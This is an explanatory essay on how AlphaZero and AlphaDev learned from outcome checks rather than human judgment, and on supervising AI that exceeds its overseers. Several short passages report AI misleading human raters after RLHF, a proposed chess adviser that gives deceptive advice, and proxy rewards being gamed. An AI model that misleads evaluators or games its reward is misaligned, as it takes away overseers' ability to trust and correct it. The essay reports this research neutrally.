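# Outcome-checking game and search systems as precedents for AI that exceeds its human supervisors

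## Human judgment and outcome checks as training signals

Between 2017 and 2025, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published three AI systems whose results surpassed those of human experts. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaDev writes short, fast routines for tasks such as sorting a list, and AlphaEvolve improves programs for problems in mathematics and engineering. In each case, a computer program rather than a person determined whether an attempt had succeeded. Such a program is called a checker. It performs an outcome check, which tests the finished result (the game won, the list sorted) regardless of how the system reached it.

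Most other training depends on human judgment, with people either supplying examples for the system to copy or rating its output. A system's supervisors are the people whose judgments would train it or approve its work if no checker did. Their judgments help only as long as they can tell good work from bad, and in some fields AI systems now produce work that few people can assess unaided. The three DeepMind systems provide evidence of what happens when a checker scores the work instead.

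The ways of training are easiest to compare on a single task, and choosing a move in a chess position will serve.

### Copying human moves

In imitation, a developer trains a neural network on records of human games, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the moves the human players made. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes a chess program trained this way, Maia. Its developers took AlphaZero's network design, trained it on human games from the free chess site Lichess, and left out the search through future moves that chess programs normally run. Maia predicts what a person of a given strength will play, whereas an ordinary chess program looks for the best move. Each of its nine versions was trained on games from one band of player ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and predicts best near that band.

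*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that a perfect imitator can do no better than the best player in its data. Suppose that k players supply the games, each equally often in every position. The imitator plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their expected scores, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

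Changing how the trained model picks its moves gets around this proof. The model gives each possible next move a probability, and sampling at a low "temperature" sharpens those probabilities so that the model nearly always plays the most likely move. If many mediocre players blunder in different ways but mostly find the decent move, the sharpened model plays the majority's choice and avoids the blunders. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. With almost deterministic sampling, the models trained on the 1000 and 1300 data both played at about 1500. The model trained on the 1500 data did not outperform the players it learned from, probably because their moves varied less and left fewer individual errors to average away.

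So imitation can beat its sources, but the gain here was modest. A rating of 1500 is close to the Lichess average, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give as 1525. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

### Rating moves

Imitation needs people who can do the task. Training on human ratings needs only people who can recognise when the task has gone well, which is often easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out a version that developers later adapted for chatbots. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks by giving each clip a score r, on the assumption that

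P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If two clips have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either, and if clip A leads by one point, the person picks it about 73% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. The system then trains to raise its predicted score, and people compare new clips as its behaviour changes. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which would be hard to demonstrate by steering its joints.

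Chess players have rated moves for decades, using marks from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good). In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted about 190,000 usable comparisons between moves in the same position from 86,767 annotated games. They used these comparisons to set the weights of the 16 features, such as material and king safety, that the chess program CUCKOO uses to evaluate a position. The program played better when trained on more comparisons. It was clearly stronger than a version with random weights, which averaged a rating of 2332, but remained well below CUCKOO with its original weights, which was rated 2966.

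The experiment does not show that this gap reflects the limit of the annotators' judgment, because the fitting procedure had not captured everything their marks contained. The learned weights agreed with the annotators on about 65% of comparisons, and the original weights on about 66%. *SentiMATE* (2019) later used another form of human opinion, scoring moves by whether players' written comments on them were positive.

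In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human judgment puts a ceiling on performance, because a rater who judges an action before seeing its consequences will mark down any strategy the rater fails to appreciate. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins by force in thirty moves, but no annotator sees why. The annotators mark it as a blunder, and training on their marks steers the program away from the winning move.

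Raters can also err in the opposite direction, by approving bad work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an earlier generation of language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on human ratings. After RLHF, human approval rose but correctness did not necessarily improve, and evaluators accepted a substantially larger share of the models' wrong answers.

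### Winning games

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward is a prediction of human preference. An outcome check can supply the reward instead. The chess program plays a game to the end, and the checker applies the rules and gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Individual moves get no reward of their own, but over many games, moves that lead to wins more often than the alternatives become more probable. The program usually also learns to estimate from a mid-game position how the game is likely to end, which lets it compare moves long before the result is known.

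People write the checker, but they only need to know the rules to do so. A developer who could not choose between two moves in a grandmaster's game can still program a test for checkmate. A queen sacrifice earns a reward if the program wins, regardless of how a human annotator would have judged the move. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* uses master-level chess as an example of a task that few people can perform but that people can score.

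The limits of what people can do or recognise therefore need not limit the training signal, but this does not guarantee that the program will improve much. A program that loses every game gets no information about which moves would have helped, so it needs opponents of suitable strength. Self-play provides them by having the program play copies of itself. The program also has to try a good move before the reward can favour it, which may take an enormous number of games.

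AlphaZero is the standard example of success. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules of the games, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) claims more generally that systems with well-defined objectives can surpass people without imitating them, through self-play, evolutionary search or large-scale simulation. Developers now also train language models with verifiable rewards, where a checker compares an answer with the known one or runs tests on code.

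Silver and Sutton want to go further and train on "grounded rewards", signals that measure the consequences of an action. Their examples include exam results for a teaching assistant and a person's report that a cake tasted good. This category is wider than outcome checks because the report on the cake is still a human judgment. It differs from an ordinary rating because the person gives it after eating the cake, rather than after only reading the recipe.

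### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Much work has no checker like the rules of chess. A legal opinion or a plan for a research programme comes with no final score, so someone has to decide whether it is good. *Scalable oversight* is the usual name for the problem of doing this when the system may be more capable than the person or weaker AI system evaluating it (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions that show how the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of aligning the training of AI models with only a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were describing systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Adding supervisors would ease a shortage of oversight,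 but it would help much less with work that none of them can judge.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) assume that human judgment is a poor proxy for the truth about superhuman decisions, so they look for contradictions instead. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to boards that were equivalent under the rules. A person could tell that at least one evaluation was wrong without knowing which. The test only catches errors that produce a contradiction, so an engine that misjudged both boards in the same way would pass.

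*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ways to strengthen the judge, including giving the weaker overseer more computing resources and having capable systems debate each other, but adds that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

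### Three meanings of "beyond human"

Writers use "superhuman" and similar words for largely unrelated achievements. One is doing a task better than any person. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, chess programs had definitively reached that point by 2005, more than a decade before AlphaZero. The strong programs of that period combined fast search with chess-specific evaluation rules, so superhuman play alone is not evidence that a program learned from outcome checks.

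Another standard is being better than the best earlier program. AlphaZero met this standard too. *Learning to Play* (2026) records that it beat Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi and its own predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go. This standard compares programs only with other programs, not with the best human player.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes results that are new to the system that produced them from results that are new to humanity. A self-taught chess program that arrives at a well-known opening has found something new only to itself. The usual example from games of a result new to humanity is Move 37, an unexpected move that AlphaZero's forerunner AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *From AGI to ASI* places such achievements, along with automated proofs of new theorems, mostly within conceptual spaces that people had already defined.

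A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A search can discover one new sorting routine even if its average attempt is worse than a competent programmer's. The two chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the weaker players, rated up to 1000 and up to 1300, outplayed everyone in their training data but were not beyond human in any of the three senses.

### Where people still enter

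A checker takes over the scoring, but people still choose the task, write the checker, supply starting material, and review the result before anyone uses it.

Chess requires little human work on the task, the checker, the starting material or the review, so that work is easy to overlook. The task already existed, with rules that players had settled long before. Writing the checker still requires some decisions, such as how to score a game that goes on too long. The starting material can be as little as the rules, or it can include millions of human games, or features such as the 16 in CUCKOO, which contain a good deal of human chess knowledge. Review hardly matters when the worst consequence of a bad move is a lost game. It matters far more for a routine that will run on other people's computers, where a mistake that the checker missed can do damage.

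### Capability and doing what people want

A system that becomes more capable than its supervisors might still not do what they want. Miller (2021), in *Chess as a testing grounds for the oracle approach to AI safety*, proposed a set-up in which a chess player receives advice from a vastly stronger program. Some programs would try to help the player win, and others would give deceptively bad advice to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was advising. Because both kinds would be very good at chess, the player could not use a program's skill to judge whether to take its advice.

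The two questions can have different answers even when there is no deception. As chess programs grew stronger, people found them less enjoyable and less instructive to play against, and developers began to weaken them on purpose for players who wanted a practice partner rather than the strongest possible move.

More often the problem is the reward. A developer who rewarded a chess program for capturing pieces might get a program that captures pieces and loses. The number of captures is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. Christiano and colleagues warned that training a robot to clean a table with a simple reward computed from its sensors will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. If the developer wants a chess program that wins, a win is hardly a proxy at all. Heart rate is a looser measure of fitness, and exam results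 are a looser measure of having learned Spanish.

Silver and Sutton, who propose these looser rewards, concede that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, produce an AI that users can steer reliably. They suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and adapts when the user reports dissatisfaction. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of autonomous learning, and the user would have to notice when the result was not what they had asked for.

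## AlphaZero: learning board games from wins and losses

AlphaZero was the third in a line of DeepMind game programs that relied less and less on human knowledge. The first, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players and then improved by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and that it also outplayed a network of the same design trained on human games. In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave the full account a year later.

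Chess and shogi required a few changes. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, which was enough for Go, where every game had a winner. AlphaZero estimated the expected result, with a draw counted as 0. AlphaGo Zero also turned each Go position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. This does not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use it, even in Go. The developers used the same algorithm and network design for all three games, with almost the same settings, and trained a separate network for each.

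### One training cycle

AlphaZero plays games against itself, using a search to choose each move. The rules determine the score of each finished game. Training then adjusts its neural network so that the network's predictions more closely match the search's move choices and the game results, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

For any position s, the network gives two predictions, written (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the network's adjustable weights. The policy p assigns a probability to each move. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. If that player would win six games in ten and lose the other four, the right value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training starts from random weights, so at first neither prediction is useful.

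Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and builds a tree of the positions it reaches. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then adds one to the visit count N of every move on the path and recalculates each move's average value Q over all the simulations that have passed through it. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the game's result instead of the network's evaluation.

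At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

and P is the probability that the network gave the move. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, while U favours moves that the network rates highly or that the search has hardly tried. Suppose that the constant of proportionality is 2 and that two moves each have P = 0.4. The first has seven visits and an average value of 0.3, so its total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.4/8 = 0.4. The second has an average value of only 0.2, but with a single visit its total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.4/2 = 0.6, and the search tries it next. If its average stays at 0.2, its total will have fallen to 0.36 after four visits, and the search will go back to the first move.

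The search's output, written π, is the share of simulation visits that each move received. In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to these shares. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the top of the tree, so that the search explores moves it would otherwise skip. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

When the game ends, the checker returns the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two labels, the visit shares from its search and the final result for the player whose turn it was. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

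l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second measures how far the network's probabilities are from the visit shares. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples.

For example, a position might have three legal moves, A, B and C, which the 800 simulations visited 500, 200 and 100 times. The network had predicted a value of 0.2, and the player to move went on to win.

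| Move | Visit share π | Network's probability p | −π × log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.573 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.229 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.201 |

The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the policy term is about 1.00, so the loss is about 1.64 before the weight penalty. The policy term reaches its minimum in this position, about 0.90, when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The update therefore pushes the probability of move A up from 0.4 towards 0.625, pushes the other two down, and pushes the value up from 0.2 towards 1. Each update is small and averages over 4,096 positions. AlphaZero's training for each game took 700,000 updates.

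If the player had lost, the value term would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, but the policy term would have been the same. The result of a game affects the policy indirectly, without marking any of the moves as good or bad. It changes the network's values, which guide later searches, and the visit shares from those searches change the policy.

### Why the cycle improves play

The visit shares are a useful training target because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network does on its own. Suppose the network assigns a high probability to capturing a certain pawn, but the opponent can reply by trapping the queen. The simulations that follow the capture soon reach that reply. The average value of the capture falls, and most of the remaining visits go to other moves. Training on the visit shares then lowers the probability that the network assigns to the capture in similar positions.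 The next search starts from better probabilities, so it wastes fewer simulations on bad moves.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to the final version of AlphaGo Zero. With five seconds per move, the full program had a rating of 5,185. When it played the network's top-ranked move without search, its rating was 3,055. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, so a lead of more than 2,000 means winning almost all of them. Still, the network had learned enough from the searches during training that, on its own, it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 with search.

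The search depends on the network's value estimates, which can be wrong. If the network overrates positions with an extra pawn and an exposed king, a longer search may find more ways to reach them. Training on the visit shares alone would then strengthen the mistake. The final score prevents this because it comes from the rules of the game, not from the network. When the program reaches the positions it overrates, it loses many of the games, and the value term then lowers its estimates.

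A single game's result is a crude label because winners also blunder, but over many games those blunders largely average out. A weakness that neither copy of the program exploits is harder to correct because it never leads to a loss. Attackers later used such weaknesses to beat KataGo, a strong Go program trained in a similar way.

### Training scale and match results

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, according to the 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The chess games took nine hours, or more than 1,300 games per second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. The Go games took 34 hours, but DeepMind trained the Go program for 13 days before the matches it published in 2018.

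This speed required a lot of hardware. In the 2018 account, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, generated the games, and 16 newer TPUs updated the network. Daylen Yang, a contributor to the chess program Stockfish, commented in Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* that AlphaZero could learn a game automatically, at least if someone had 5,000 TPUs to train it. AlphaZero needed far less hardware to play, running on one machine with four TPUs in the matches.

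In the 2018 matches, AlphaZero played against some of the strongest chess and shogi programs. Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and Elmo was the 2017 world champion among shogi programs. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
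| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | Won 61% of games |

The Go result is the least impressive of the three as a measure of strength, because AlphaZero played the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, although DeepMind had also trained a larger one for 40 days. The match did show that AlphaZero could win without using the eightfold symmetry of the Go board.

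These opponents were all programs, so the matches are only indirect evidence of superhuman play. The inference is safe, though, because chess programs had outplayed the best people for years, programs like Elmo had recently beaten human shogi champions, and AlphaGo Zero had won every game against the program that beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than its opponents, about 60,000 per second in chess compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes each side will choose its best move and skips lines that cannot affect the decision. It evaluated positions using features and weights that strong players and programmers worked out. AlphaZero used its policy to concentrate on a few promising lines. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and it won 46% of games against Elmo with a hundredth of the time.

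The 2017 preprint suggests why Monte Carlo tree search might suit a neural network better than alpha-beta search. A neural network can sometimes badly misjudge a position. Alpha-beta search looks for the best line, so one badly overvalued position can determine the move. AlphaZero's search averages the values of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. The matches did not test this explanation separately.

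### The dispute over the first Stockfish match

The 1,000-game match was DeepMind's second between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In the first, reported in the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Many people in computer chess thought the conditions had been unfair. The chess journalist Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, recalled complaints that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" while Stockfish had been crippled.

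Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory. It stores positions it has already analysed in a hash table to avoid analysing them again, and the preprint gives the table's size as 1 gigabyte, for a program examining 70 million positions per second. (Albert Silver's article gives 32 megabytes, which would have been a much worse handicap, but the preprint is the better source for its own match.) Critics also objected that both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on difficult ones. They also found it hard to compare AlphaZero's four TPUs with Stockfish's ordinary processors.

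The second match addressed most of these criticisms. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* records that Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes for its hash table, and tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces. These were its settings from the final of the 2016 championship. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, pointed out that Stockfish also managed its own time. DeepMind added matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a variant with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. AlphaZero won these matches and others that began from common human openings or from the positions used in the championship.

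AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish did shrink in the second match, though. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57.45% in the second, which the Elo formula converts to leads of about 100 and 52 rating points. The critics may therefore have been right that the conditions of the first match held Stockfish back, although the longer games in the second may also have led to more draws.

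The hardware could not be matched exactly, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. Silver and colleagues compared the speed of one of AlphaZero's TPUs to that of a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. The matches with reduced thinking time are better evidence, since AlphaZero kept winning with only a tenth of the time. In any case, the dispute was about which of two superhuman programs was stronger. Even a drawn match would have shown that a program could learn from wins and losses to play as well as one that experts had refined for decades.

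### Chess programs since AlphaZero

DeepMind published an outline of the algorithm and 210 of the chess games against Stockfish, but kept AlphaZero itself private. Others therefore confirmed the method with their own programs, most importantly Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source reimplementation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that Lc0 was still competing at the highest level of computer chess (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They also credited neural networks and reinforcement learning with a surge of improvement in chess programs generally.

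AlphaZero's strength relative to current programs is unknown. The Stockfish it beat is now many years old, so the match is little evidence of how AlphaZero would fare against a current version. Albert Silver also reported in 2018 that DeepMind already had a stronger AlphaZero than the one in the published matches.

### What people learned from AlphaZero

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the full results, included strong players' reactions to the program's style. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, found that it valued material less than other programs did and would give up pieces early for long-term advantages. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest shogi players, observed that it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory, and remained in control. These were impressions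 that DeepMind had chosen to publish. Later studies examined the network's internal workings.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether a program that had never seen a human game had learned human chess concepts. They fitted simple formulas to the network's internal activity to try to recover concepts such as a threat of checkmate or the balance of material, and recovered many of them at least partly. A successful formula shows that the network contains the information but not that it uses it, so they also tried to predict the network's evaluations of positions from the pieces on the board. After about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights for each piece were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

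AlphaZero also learned in a familiar order, with material mattering first and king safety and mobility becoming important later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results and gave much the same account. The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version at 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the later version valuing the pieces more accurately.

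Historically, human chess players at first overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn two squares and gradually took up other first moves, whereas AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, where human experts consider two replies equally good, AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of around 90% in two of the four runs and gave the other reply a probability of between 85% and 90% in the other two. An outcome check does not favor either of two methods that win equally often, so chance events in training can decide between them, which is harmless in chess.

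Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. For a given position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's tree search selected with weaker lines that it rejected. They then looked for a "concept", a direction in the network's internal activity on which the selected line scored higher than the weaker ones at every step.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered first for teachability and then for novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

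Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first tried to find the best move unaided. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no verbal explanation. Finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
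| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts in the study, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, so that the opponent would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. A supervisor rating moves one at a time could easily have marked AlphaZero's first bishop move as pointless, which is the kind of error that Silver and Sutton feared from human judgment.

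Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study is a proof of concept. It had four participants, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. A "correct" answer meant the move that AlphaZero chose, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Even so, the results suggest that people can learn some of what a program discovered on its own. They also show that this is difficult, since some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to earlier ones.

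### The human inputs

DeepMind chose to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, two-player games in which both players can see the whole board and the rules decide who has won. Writing the checker mostly meant programming those rules. When a game went on too long, the developers counted it as a draw in chess and shogi, and scored the board as it stood in Go. AlphaZero's success is strong evidence that a system can surpass its supervisors, but much weaker evidence that such a system will do what they want when the checker only approximates it, because in these games a win was exactly what the developers wanted.

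AlphaZero started without human games, opening moves or piece values, but its developers gave it other help. According to the 2017 preprint, they arranged the network's inputs and outputs to match the grid of the board and scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. They also reused most of the training and search settings from AlphaGo Zero, which came from their earlier work on Go. Most valuably, they supplied the rules in a form that the search could run. Before every move, AlphaZero could try hundreds of moves in simulation and compute exactly what position would follow each one, without risk and with very little computation.

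Review played the smallest part, since nobody had to understand or approve a move before AlphaZero played it. DeepMind tested the finished program against other programs, and experts such as Sadler and Habu selected and analysed some of its games.

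## AlphaDev: sorting routines scored by correctness and speed

Chess already had rules and a definition of winning, but to apply AlphaZero's method to computer programs, DeepMind had to invent a game in which a winning position was a useful program. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe the resulting system, AlphaDev, which writes a program one instruction at a time. Its best-known programs sort three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists usually split them into smaller and smaller pieces and sort the smallest ones with a routine like these, so computers run these short routines constantly.

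AlphaDev writes in assembly language, where each line is a single instruction to the processor. Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, which a program called a compiler translates into assembly. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) explain in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, that they expected to find improvements at this level that would be hard to discover in a higher-level language.

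### The assembly game

In this single-player game, each turn adds one instruction to the end of a program. The game's state consists of the program so far and the values it leaves in memory and in the registers (the few slots where a processor does its work) after running on a set of test lists. Sorting a list of fixed length takes only three kinds of instruction. A move instruction copies a value from one place to another, a compare instruction records which of two values is larger, and a conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way. Routines that accept lists of several lengths also need jumps, which send the processor to another part of the program.

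After each move, the checker runs the program on the test lists and compares its output with the correctly sorted lists to calculate the reward for correctness. To reward speed, the developers penalised every added instruction in some training runs and measured the program's running time in others. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and AlphaDev wins if it has written a correct, fast program. Most programs fail because one wrong instruction can undo the instructions before it.

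AlphaDev learns through the same cycle of search and training as AlphaZero. The main change is that the network makes two value predictions, one for correctness and one for running time. To time a program, the developers ran it on 10,000 random inputs and repeated the measurement across several machines. They took the fifth percentile of the results because other work on a machine almost always makes a program look slower than it is. This process was slow, so AlphaDev used the predicted time during its searches and needed real timings for less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took two days at most.

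### The swap move

Human programmers usually sort very short lists with a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that each swap two values if they are in the wrong order. One network for three values A, B and C compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B. After the first comparison, B ≤ C. The other two comparisons then produce

- first place: min(A, B, C)
- second place: max(min(A, C), B)
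- third place: max(A, C).

AlphaDev found a program that computes min(A, B) for the first place instead of min(A, B, C). The result is the same because B ≤ C, so C cannot be smaller than both A and B.

The usual version computes min(A, C) and copies it into the register that held A, ready for the last comparison. AlphaDev's version skips this copy and leaves A where it is. If min(A, C) is smaller than B, it must be A, since C is at least as large as B, and A is already in the right place. Otherwise B is the smallest value, and the program writes it over A.

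With the list 5, 9, 4, the first comparison gives 5, 4, 9, and the shortcut correctly picks min(5, 4) = 4. Without that first comparison, it would pick min(5, 9) = 5 and put the wrong number first. A programmer who saw only the shortened part could reasonably take it for a bug, which is why Mankowitz and Michi compare it to AlphaGo's Move 37. The comparison is generous for a saving of one instruction, but a compiler would not normally find the trick. Ullrich and Hack note in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024) that removing the copy requires reasoning about the minimums and maximums, which the usual compiler optimisations do not do.

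AlphaDev found a similar shortcut, the "copy move", in a network for eight values. It replaced max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)), because earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C).

### Results against human benchmarks

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev's programs with the best human-written ones they knew of. "Sort 3" sorts exactly three numbers, while "VarSort3" accepts up to three. To test whether the method worked beyond sorting, they also applied it to VarInt, which decodes compressed integers, and to a problem from a programming competition. The running times are readings from a processor counter, and lower is better.

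| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time, human | Time, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | | |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | | |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | | |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 295,358 | 97,184 |
| Competition problem | 13 | 29 | 86,056 | 75,973 |

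AlphaDev's routine was one instruction shorter than the human one for sort 3, four shorter for sort 5 and the same length for sort 4. Its variable-length routines were much shorter than the human ones, but the time savings were modest: 3.9% for VarSort3, 5.3% for VarSort4 and 5.8% for VarSort5. The lengths and times for these variable-length routines come from separate training runs, one rewarding short programs and the other fast ones. The human VarSort4 checks the length of the list and calls a separate sorting network for each case. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers and then, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified routine to put it in its place.

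The number of instructions was not always a good proxy for speed. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the correlation between length and running time across many correct programs. It was at least 0.98 for the fixed-length routines they tested, but 0.65 for VarSort3, −0.02 for VarSort4 and −0.68 for VarSort5, where longer programs tended to be faster. A reward for short programs would, for example, have penalized AlphaDev's solution to the competition problem, which was more than twice as long as the human one but took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

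### "Up to 70%" faster

DeepMind also announced that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 elements. Both figures compare a C++ version of the routines with the code they replaced in libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM.

The 70% figure is for lists of five. On an Intel Skylake processor, the time to sort five 32-bit integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, or by 71%. The saving is smaller for long lists because most of the work there is splitting the list, which AlphaDev did not change. The developers timed lists of 262,144 elements with three types of number on three processors. Sorting became between 0.5% and 2.8% faster in seven of the nine combinations, did not change significantly in one, and became 1.2% slower for decimal numbers on the Skylake processor. *Modify std::sort*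 (nilayvaish, 2022) changed how the same library function splits lists and reported gains of up to 50% for numbers.

Most of the gain on short lists came from replacing the library's old routines with sorting networks of a kind people had designed long before AlphaDev. AlphaDev's sort 4 was no shorter than the human benchmark, but it cut the running time in the library by 57% to 75% because the library had not been using that benchmark. The old routines used branches, points where the program continues in one of two ways depending on a comparison. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions that follow, and with random data it often predicts wrong and has to discard that work. Sorting networks avoid this by using conditional moves instead of branches.

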